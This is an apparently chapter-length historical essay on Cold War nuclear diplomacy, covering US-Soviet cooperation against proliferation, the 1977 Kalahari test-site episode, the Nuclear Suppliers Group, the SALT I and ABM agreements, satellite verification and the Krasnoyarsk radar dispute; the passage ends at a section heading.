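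Nicholas Miller gives most weight to China's test. In 1963 American intelligence agencies thought that India would probably not respond to a Chinese bomb with a weapons programme. After the test in 1964 they thought the chances were better than even that it would. That November Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which warned that other countries might follow and urged him to pursue a treaty. Coe replies that the change began in 1961, when Kennedy was already tightening control of American weapons in Europe and discouraging allies from getting the bomb. He also asks why the United States could stop most other countries from getting the bomb after China's test if one new nuclear state leads to many more.

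Miller's argument about timing is stronger. Kennedy offered France missiles for its nuclear force if it would join the NATO fleet, which does not suggest that French independence had turned him against sharing. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that discussions after China's test led Washington to drop the fleet. Nuti's account seems the most convincing on Soviet motives. The collusion theory better explains why the two governments wanted rules for everyone. Gilpatric's committee thought that the United States could succeed only with Soviet help, and Moscow would not have helped enforce a rule that exempted America's friends. The theory is less helpful in explaining why the superpowers had already cooperated on the IAEA and the test ban when, by Coe and Vaynman's account, both still saw advantages in selective sharing.

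### The complaint of a cartel

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty see the nuclear powers as much like a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep competitors out. The treaty let five states keep their weapons. States without the bomb that joined gave up the right to build it and accepted inspection, and in return they got a vague promise of disarmament. India, which had asked for firm commitments to disarm, refused to sign, and Brazil also stayed out.

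The superpowers also made exceptions for friendly states. In 1969 Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1975 China's vice premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian colleague that Washington regarded treaties as pieces of paper that anyone could tear up. China was not an impartial critic, since it had its own bomb by then and had not joined the treaty.

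Defenders reply that the treaty also protected the states that gave something up. Most countries had more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than they could gain from their own. By joining, each gave up an option it would rather not use. In return, it got inspectors in its neighbours' reactors and two superpowers with an interest in stopping cheats. The cartel and bargain explanations are therefore compatible, and Coe and Vaynman combine them. It was practical for the superpowers to coerce a few states only because most were willing to join. This doesn't make the terms fair, but it helps explain why nearly every country eventually accepted them.

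More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason so few do, since American military guarantees and the threat of sanctions also held countries back. Its early results were discouraging. West Germany, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa did not ratify it at first, and by Miller's count Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976.

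## Enforcing nonproliferation together: export rules and the 1977 South African test site

In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon, and asked for help in preventing it. The United States and its allies pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place. By then the superpowers had also spent almost three years working with other exporters on rules for selling nuclear technology. Neither South Africa nor France, the countries they most needed to persuade, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

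### Two shafts in the Kalahari

South Africa's white minority government ran a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, that enriched uranium without international inspection. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, first to the level needed for reactor fuel and, if continued, to the level needed for bombs. South Africa had also drilled two shafts 750 feet deep for underground nuclear tests at Vastrap, a remote site in the Kalahari Desert, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

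A Soviet satellite passed over the site on July 3 and 4. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, who study nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute, think a Soviet spy in the South African navy had probably told Moscow where to look. Soviet officials apparently never acknowledged any source except satellites. At the time, an American intelligence official attributed the discovery to better Soviet cameras, made in East Germany, according to the newspaper report *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Better cameras might explain how Soviet analysts recognised the site, but they don't explain why the analysts were examining that area.

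Moscow told Washington about the test site on August 6, 1977. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that Brezhnev asked Carter for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging. Soviet diplomats also approached Britain, France and West Germany. The Soviet Union had no influence of its own in Pretoria, while the United States and France were South Africa's main suppliers of nuclear equipment and material.

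On August 8 the Soviet news agency TASS published the accusation. The same day Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. Two days later, in a draft reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), Christopher asked for the site's coordinates, size and configuration. An American satellite had already photographed the site on July 4, but either nobody had recognised it in the pictures or those who had did not tell Christopher.

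American analysts soon found the site. On August 13 Philip Farley (1977), a State Department official, wrote in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, as the Soviets had said. He did not know whether a test was imminent, but he thought it essential to act at once.

### Pressure on Pretoria

Farley proposed that the United States and France ask to inspect the site within days. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. He thought South Africa was very unlikely to let inspectors see a real test site. He could accept South Africa quietly dismantling the site without admitting anything, provided it also joined the treaty and opened its nuclear plants to inspection. He also wanted to make sure that Israel did not associate itself with South Africa on the matter.

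By August 19 the United States had an inspection team ready to fly but would take South Africa's word for now, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977). Washington asked South Africa for assurances that it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no nuclear test would take place in South Africa. An international conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos, Nigeria, and American officials expected African governments to demand action against South Africa there and at the United Nations.

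South Africa gave all three assurances privately. On August 22 Christopher reported the result to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, but passed on only two of the assurances, according to his *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He left out the denial about the site itself, which his own department did not believe. Dobrynin called the assurances a first step in the right direction. Carter announced the South African promises the next day. The South African prime minister, John Vorster, complained that others had ignored his country's offer of its enrichment process for peaceful use, according to the *Press* (1977), a New Zealand newspaper.

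American officials knew that the promises were weak. Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg (1977) warned in *South African Nuclear Issue*, a memorandum for Carter, that South Africa could still make bomb material and test a device at very short notice. Joining the treaty would not open the Kalahari site to inspectors, because South Africa had declared no nuclear material there. They also feared that other countries would conclude they could build a test site, or even a bomb, and escape punishment as long as they did not set one off. Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, told the president that the intelligence agencies expected South Africa to continue its weapons programme and eventually test.

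Carter's main aim was to prevent the test. He wrote on another of Brzezinski's memoranda that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they had to: "Let them save face" (quoted in Pierce 2023, *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*). Brzezinski rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask". In September Carter approved asking South Africa to commit to the treaty and open Valindaba to inspection, but South Africa did not join the treaty until 1991.

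South Africa stopped its preparations and never tested a bomb in the Kalahari, but it went on to build six bombs. It was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk's government ended the programme and destroyed them. De Klerk revealed this in 1993. American intelligence agencies had correctly judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*).

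It is hard to tell how close South Africa had come to a test, or whether diplomacy stopped it. In an August 22 cable, *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), the State Department told its ambassador in Tokyo that its information did not suggest a test was imminent. Moscow had also made the site public before Western governments applied any serious pressure, so South Africa could no longer hope to test there in secret.

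Soviet newspapers meanwhile accused the United States, its NATO allies and Israel of helping South Africa get the bomb. The accusation was useful propaganda in Africa, and it may also have helped Moscow's private request by giving Washington a charge to disprove. When Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, spoke at the United Nations in September, the American diplomat James Leonard called his remarks on the subject "careful and moderate". The Americans also took a risk, because they wanted South African help in negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia.

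### Rules for sellers

India set off a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India, and the United States had supplied heavy water to help run it. Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*.

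The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspection of exported nuclear materials and equipment but did not cover technical knowledge. A committee of exporting countries led by Claude Zangger, a Swiss academic, had drawn up a list of goods that should trigger inspections. The list left out technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. France, a major exporter, did not belong to the committee. Exporters faced something like a prisoner's dilemma, because any country that insisted on strict terms could lose the sale to France.

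Kissinger had been dismissive of the treaty under Nixon, and in 1974 he still did not want the United States to bear the burden of preventing proliferation alone. On August 2 he told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so he saw no reason for Americans to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He chose a discreet meeting of the leading exporters over a large public conference, and began by approaching Moscow and Paris.

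The Soviet Union was easy to persuade. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, observed that Moscow was at least as strict as Washington on every kind of nuclear export. In October 1974 the State Department sent the American embassy in Moscow a set of proposed rules. Under these rules, exporters would not supply nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes, and would require IAEA safeguards on everything they sold. They would show special restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and attach strict conditions to sales in unstable regions.

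By December Moscow had agreed to attend, although it would be the only communist government there. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, so it would lose little from strict rules, which would also restrain its Western competitors.

France took much longer. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and did not want other exporters to outvote or isolate them. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. The matter became more urgent when American officials learned that West Germany planned to sell nuclear technology to Brazil with safeguards the Americans considered too loose.

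In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Seven governments met secretly in London on April 25: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Without it, a country could buy an inspected reactor and still build an uninspected one. France objected that the condition amounted to imposing the treaty on countries that had not signed it. The United States had favoured Canada's idea but stayed out of the argument to keep France in the group, and Canada gave way.

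The guidelines that the seven governments completed in November 1975 required buyers to guard nuclear material, accept IAEA safeguards on their imports, and promise not to make nuclear explosives. They called only for "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines had no legal force, and each government applied them itself. They also omitted dual-use equipment. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was trying to buy electrical inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also power the machines that enrich uranium.

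Seven more countries joined in 1976, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Carter tried to revive full-scope safeguards the next year, but France and West Germany refused, and the French talked of leaving. To answer suspicions of a secret cartel, the members agreed to let the IAEA publish the guidelines, which it did in February 1978. The group did not meet again until the early 1990s, after the Gulf War had revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. It finally adopted full-scope safeguards but later made an exception for India.

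### Officials who knew each other

In *Once and Future Partners*, Potter and Bidgood collect seven cases in which the superpowers worked together against proliferation, including the Kalahari episode and the export rules. They argue that the two governments held similar views on most questions and that their top leaders supported cooperation. Each government also had officials whose job was to promote nonproliferation, such as the staff of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. After India's explosion, contacts became more routine. For much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior officials from the two countries met every six months to discuss nonproliferation, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

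Potter and Bidgood also argue that personal relationships mattered. Their War on the Rocks article *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes the friendship between Bunn, the American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev. The two men spent time together outside work and agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike near Lake Geneva. Timerbaev, who went on to work on the export rules, later recalled their "deep mutual trust".

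American and Soviet officials spent two years drafting a convention to ban radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Americans had proposed it because they thought a Soviet proposal to ban new weapons was too broad. The draft never became a treaty, and by the 1990s it was no longer on the agenda in Geneva. Potter and Bidgood credit the talks with making it easier to cooperate in other negotiations.

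The book covers only cases in which the superpowers cooperated, so it cannot show by itself which of these causes mattered most. Regular meetings and friendships may have resulted from a shared interest as much as they caused cooperation. Personal ties plainly help with drafting a treaty, but the Kalahari episode began with a message from Brezhnev to Carter. Habit probably still helped there, since officials in both countries were used to discussing satellite intelligence in their arms talks. The six-monthly meetings are better evidence that routine mattered, because they continued when relations were at their worst.

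### Israel and other exceptions

Israel is a useful test because the superpowers did not act together against its bomb, although the same agencies and many of the same officials were involved. Nixon had accepted an undeclared Israeli arsenal in 1969, and Kissinger went along with it in the mid-1970s, even while trying to restrain Pakistan. In 1977, American officials worried that Israel and South Africa might be cooperating on nuclear weapons, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*.

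In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a small nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) concludes that it was most likely an Israeli test, possibly with South African help, though others have blamed a technical fault or a natural event. The United States never accused Israel, although in 1977 it had demanded assurances from South Africa within days of suspecting that it was only preparing a test.

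The superpowers' interests may explain the difference. Israel was an important American partner, and Moscow had few ways to pressure it. Washington eased its pressure on Pakistan once it needed to send arms through the country to Afghanistan, and Moscow did not criticise India, a friendly country, for its 1974 nuclear explosion. South Africa had commercial ties to the West, but few governments were willing to defend it. Experienced officials and regular meetings made cooperation quicker, but they were not enough when one superpower had a strong reason to protect the country concerned.

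### The decline after 2014

The Russian analyst Semenov recalls in *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation Under Trump Administration* that Gromyko once called nonproliferation the only silk thread connecting Moscow and Washington. Cooperation continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1991 until 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, American specialists helped Russia protect its nuclear weapons and materials from theft. Russia also broke off talks with the United States on discouraging countries from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Semenov points out that Ukraine had been Russia's main partner on that subject.

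At the treaty's 2015 review conference, the American and Russian delegations quarrelled over missiles and Ukraine but still submitted joint papers. By 2018 they were insulting each other at a preparatory meeting in Geneva. One Russian delegate suggested that the United States had violated the treaty by bombing Hiroshima in 1945, although the treaty dates from 1968.

Russian and American experts blame different things. Semenov says that both countries still wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but that Russia preferred diplomacy while the United States relied on political pressure and "brutal force". Bidgood and Potter (2021), in *End of an Era*, also criticise American conduct, including the withdrawal from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but they stress that officials from the two countries had fewer occasions to meet, which made trust harder to rebuild.

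Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and supported United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but its interests have since changed. According to the Quincy Institute, it came to rely on weapons from both countries after invading Ukraine in 2022, and it now opposes American pressure on their nuclear programmes. Russia is doing for Iran and North Korea roughly what the United States did for Pakistan in the 1980s. It also blocked agreement at the treaty's 2022 review conference. The American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 gave Russia another reason to doubt that the United States wanted a negotiated solution.

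By 2026 little of the old partnership was left. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired that February. Both countries still belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has grown to 48 members. The group keeps the consensus rule that Kissinger accepted to bring in the French, so either country can block a change to the guidelines.

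## Limiting missiles and missile defences, 1969–1972

While the superpowers were keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, their own arsenals kept growing. They first agreed to limit these arsenals on May 26, 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. Neither limited warheads, and both countries went on to build thousands more.

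### The argument against defences

The case for a government promising not to defend its people against missiles depends on how such a defence would affect the other side's ability to retaliate.

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. Each missile carries one warhead, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it four times out of five. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, 200 of B's missiles survive. B can fire them at A's cities, so A has good reason not to attack.

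Suppose A also has 200 interceptors, each of which always stops one warhead. If B attacked A's cities with all 1,000 missiles, 800 would get through. But if A struck first, its interceptors would face only B's 200 surviving missiles and could stop them all. If B had 200 interceptors too, whichever side struck first could block the other's retaliation. In a crisis, each would therefore be tempted to strike first, even if neither wanted a war.

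B would probably respond before a crisis. If it built 200 more missiles, 400 would survive an attack, and 200 of those could again reach A's cities. A would then face 1,200 missiles and want more missiles and interceptors. B could instead put three warheads on each of its original missiles. The 200 surviving missiles would then carry 600 warheads, and 400 would get through.

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile's warheads each hit a separate target, also help an attacker. With three warheads per missile, A could aim two at every one of B's 1,000 silos and use only 667 missiles. About 40 of B's missiles would survive, carrying 120 warheads, too few to get past 200 interceptors. A would still have 333 missiles in reserve.

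These numbers exaggerate the danger, because real interceptors would often have missed and neither side could reliably find the other's missile submarines. But planners had to prepare for what a rival's defences might become. The United States began developing MIRVs in 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet defences. The system the Soviet Union then built around Moscow had only 64 interceptors when the ABM Treaty was signed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

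### Kosygin at Glassboro

Johnson met Kosygin at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, on June 23 and 25, 1967, two weeks after their hotline exchanges over the Middle East war. At lunch, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on both missiles and missile defences. He had come to think that the two countries were following an "insane road", a phrase the National Security Archive (2021) quotes from that month.

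Kosygin angrily replied that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", according to the historian Hal Brands, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. The official American summary, Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records a calmer reply, in which Kosygin blamed tension on offensive weapons and said that he would discuss offence and defence only together. He was also still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which Kosygin considered a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson and McNamara repeatedly told him that they wanted to limit both. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that two days later Kosygin again complained that the proposals covered only defensive systems. He added that talk of cutting military budgets was academic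 while the Vietnam War continued.

The Foreign Service Journal suggests that Soviet political leaders had never heard the argument in any detail, because the military controlled nuclear doctrine. But according to a British record at the National Security Archive, Kosygin had told British ministers earlier that year that he fully understood the technicalities and cost of missile defence.

Kosygin had other reasons to refuse. He had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up before they negotiated (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and in late 1966 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of 1968. A freeze would have preserved that lead. The Soviet Union built much faster than the Pentagon expected. A White House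 analyst later put its 1968 total at 900, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016).

After the Glassboro summit, Johnson ordered a thin national missile defence. Nixon replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos first and might later grow to twelve sites. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote.

Soviet policy had begun to change by then. In June 1968 Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he was ready for a more concrete exchange on strategic arms, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks. When they opened, the Soviet side wanted strict limits on defences. Soviet leaders may have come to accept McNamara's reasoning, but self-interest is enough to explain the change. They no longer needed to stall, and American defences were now more likely to grow than their own.

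### Delegations and a back channel

The official talks began in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, and later alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. Kissinger and Ambassador Dobrynin had been meeting privately since February. Nixon wanted progress on missiles to depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, but Dobrynin saw no connection between the two.

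The White House did not trust its own negotiators. Nixon asked Paul Nitze, one of Smith's delegates, to report to him secretly on anything Nitze disapproved of, but Nitze declined. Kissinger also tried to keep Smith from meeting Dobrynin.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country's missile defences to its capital. The Soviet delegation quickly agreed, which was awkward for the Americans because their Safeguard system was meant to protect missile fields. That August the Americans offered a complete ban as an alternative, but the Soviets preferred the original proposal. In January 1971 Smith tried to revive the ban. Two days later Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system while the United States built three sites to protect missiles. Kieninger thinks Kissinger did this to block the ban.

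Moscow wanted to settle missile defences before discussing missiles, while Washington wanted a single agreement covering both. On April 23, 1971, Dobrynin accepted that the two sets of talks could overlap, and the governments announced the compromise on May 20. When Semenov sounded out Smith that July about a total ban on missile defences, Nixon refused to reopen the question. The back channel had broken the deadlock, but it had also allowed two men to rule out an option that the delegations were still exploring.

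By the time Kissinger went secretly to Moscow in April 1972, the opening to China had given Soviet leaders another reason to reach an agreement. North Vietnam had just launched a major offensive, and Nixon considered cancelling the summit. In early May he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT.

### The terms of May 1972

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
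| Launch tubes on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Defensive sites | 2 (1 from 1974) | 2 (1 from 1974) |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |

The Interim Agreement covered launchers that were working or under construction. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a "holding action" to give the two sides time to negotiate something better. Either country could add submarine launchers above its starting level only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,347 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had 576 in 1969, or American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory.

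The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept a site in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976.

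The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Its rules on radars mattered just as much, because a country could build interceptors fairly quickly but needed years to build the large radars that guided them. Each side therefore promised to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where it could detect an attack but was poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

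### Why the agreement counted launchers

Satellites could photograph a silo under construction or a submarine in a shipyard, but their pictures could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The negotiators limited things that each side could count from outside, such as silos and submarines.

American intelligence could detect flight tests of MIRVs, but once a country had finished testing, nobody outside could tell which of its missiles carried several warheads. A test ban would therefore work only if it began before testing was finished. The United States had made seven test flights of its land-based MIRV by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

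That month Smith proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon would not let Smith make the offer.

Congress wanted a MIRV ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected Moscow to reject. The proposal required on-site inspection, which Moscow opposed, and banned testing and deployment but not production. The United States had nearly finished its own tests, so it could have kept making MIRVs for storage, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. Moscow made an equally self-serving counter-offer, which banned production and deployment but allowed testing so that Soviet engineers could catch up.

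Kieninger calls the failure to ban MIRVs a mistake and holds Nixon and Kissinger mainly responsible. They wanted to keep the American lead. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze, and the Soviet delegation never raised MIRVs during the first round of talks.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them the next year. In March 1973 Kissinger warned of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if the United States could not limit them. He proposed that Moscow stop testing them on land-based missiles, although the United States had already deployed land-based missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

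When each missile could attack only one target, the 1,710 American missiles could threaten at most 1,710 targets. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that with the same number of launchers the United States had about 5,900 warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's 3,700. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles alone. By 1990 each country had more than 11,000 strategic warheads, including those on bombers.

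SALT II, signed in 1979, partly solved the counting problem. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV, so neither side had to look under the nose cone. By then, however, both had deployed hundreds of MIRVs.

### Spy satellites in a treaty

Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would use its own "national technical means of verification" to check the other's compliance, and the Interim Agreement had the same rule. The phrase covered satellites, radars and listening posts, but the treaty did not define it, so neither government had to reveal what it could see. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, such as building in roofed shipyards.

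In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. In 1972 the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, which they would use to check compliance with the treaty. These checks revealed few new secrets, because the satellites were already taking pictures.

Pictures can be ambiguous, so the treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from the two countries could raise complaints in private. They could also share information voluntarily, agree on how to dismantle weapons and discuss amendments, but the commission could not punish anyone.

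In 1973, for example, American satellites spotted new Soviet silos of an unusual design. If they were for missiles, they broke the freeze. Soviet officials said they were launch-control centres, and American intelligence eventually agreed. By the late 1970s, according to the official American account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of*, every Soviet activity that Washington had questioned had either stopped or been satisfactorily explained. Among critics, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that judging such cases by the letter of the agreements, while ignoring their political context, could be self-defeating.

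### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The most serious dispute was over a radar at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government approved it in September 1979 as part of a plan for new early-warning radars, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). The radar would close a gap in coverage to the north-east, through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles.

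A legal site for the radar would have been somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was little infrastructure. Two former Soviet insiders cited in Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) recalled that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site mainly because it was cheaper. The Soviet government prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

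American satellites had photographed the radar building by the summer of 1983. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that American analysts thought it could direct interceptors for much of Soviet Asia. They were probably wrong. Podvig lists this type of radar as working at a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres, far longer than that of the radar built to guide Moscow's interceptors, so it would have been less precise. But the treaty also restricted early-warning radars, and even prominent American supporters of arms control, including McNamara and Smith, called this one a violation.

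The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission without success. Moscow repeated its cover story and complained about American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, which were not on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that it was only modernising radars that predated the treaty. This defence was arguable because the rule applied to future radars, but the new equipment was far more capable than the old.

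In private, Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on how to give up the radar in return for American concessions. The memorandum appears in George Washington University's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The officials suggested mothballing all three disputed radars. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

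Construction had stopped the month before, but the Soviet Union still refused to tear the radar down. At a treaty review in Geneva in August 1988, the United States said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union did so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range weapons, and in September 1989 Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Moscow would dismantle the radar without conditions.

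On October 23 Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That explanation is hard to reconcile with Katayev's note, written nearly three years earlier, and with the memorandum Shevardnadze himself had signed. Demolition began in May 1990.

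Verification worked in this case, since satellites found the radar years before it could have operated. Getting the Soviet Union to comply took six more years and depended on a leader who valued another agreement more than the radar.

### Did SALT reward the Soviet build-up?

American critics objected to the unequal ceilings from the start. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, warned the White House that it could not defend the ceilings by saying the Soviet Union had an active missile programme and the United States did not. He predicted that most Americans would ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". Congress approved the Interim Agreement but asked that any future treaty set equal levels.

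Critics also argued that the 1972 agreements had fixed the Soviet lead in launchers, and that the American lead in warheads would not last. Soviet missiles were generally larger and could eventually carry more warheads. By the late 1970s opponents of SALT II were warning that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American missiles in their silos. They thought the 1972 agreements had formally accepted Soviet superiority in launchers and lulled Americans into neglecting their own forces.

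*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written for briefing the public and Congress, sets out the administration's defence of the agreements. It argues that the Soviet Union was in full production, while the agreements affected no current American offensive programme. It adds that the United States could not have competed in numbers of missiles before 1978, and that Congress would probably have limited Safeguard anyway. It therefore urges people to compare the agreements with what would have happened without them, rather than with an ideal treaty.

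The defenders were right about launchers. The freeze stopped a Soviet programme without blocking anything the United States was planning to build, and the unequal numbers left out bombers, in which the United States led. The critics were right that launcher limits would not contain the growth of Soviet striking power, but the United States had helped create that problem by refusing to give up its own MIRVs while a ban was still possible.

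The ABM Treaty's effect is harder to judge. It very likely prevented an expensive race in defences. In theory, limiting defences should also have reduced the need for more warheads, and the main official reason for MIRVs had been to overwhelm Soviet defences. Yet both countries kept deploying MIRVs after the treaty limited those defences to 100 interceptors. By then their military planners wanted the extra warheads to attack more targets, including each other's silos.

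### The end of the ABM Treaty

American support for the treaty weakened long before the United States left it. In March 1983 Reagan called for a national shield against missiles, and in October 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space-based lasers and other new defences. Many senators objected, because the Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 on the understanding that it banned such tests. Reagan's successors kept to that understanding in practice.

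Either country could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. He argued that the main danger now came from terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against them. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

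## Inspectors on the ground: the 1987 missile treaty and the 1988 joint test experiment

On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officers then inspected Soviet missile bases and lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet leaders had refused such access since the 1940s.

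### Why Moscow had refused

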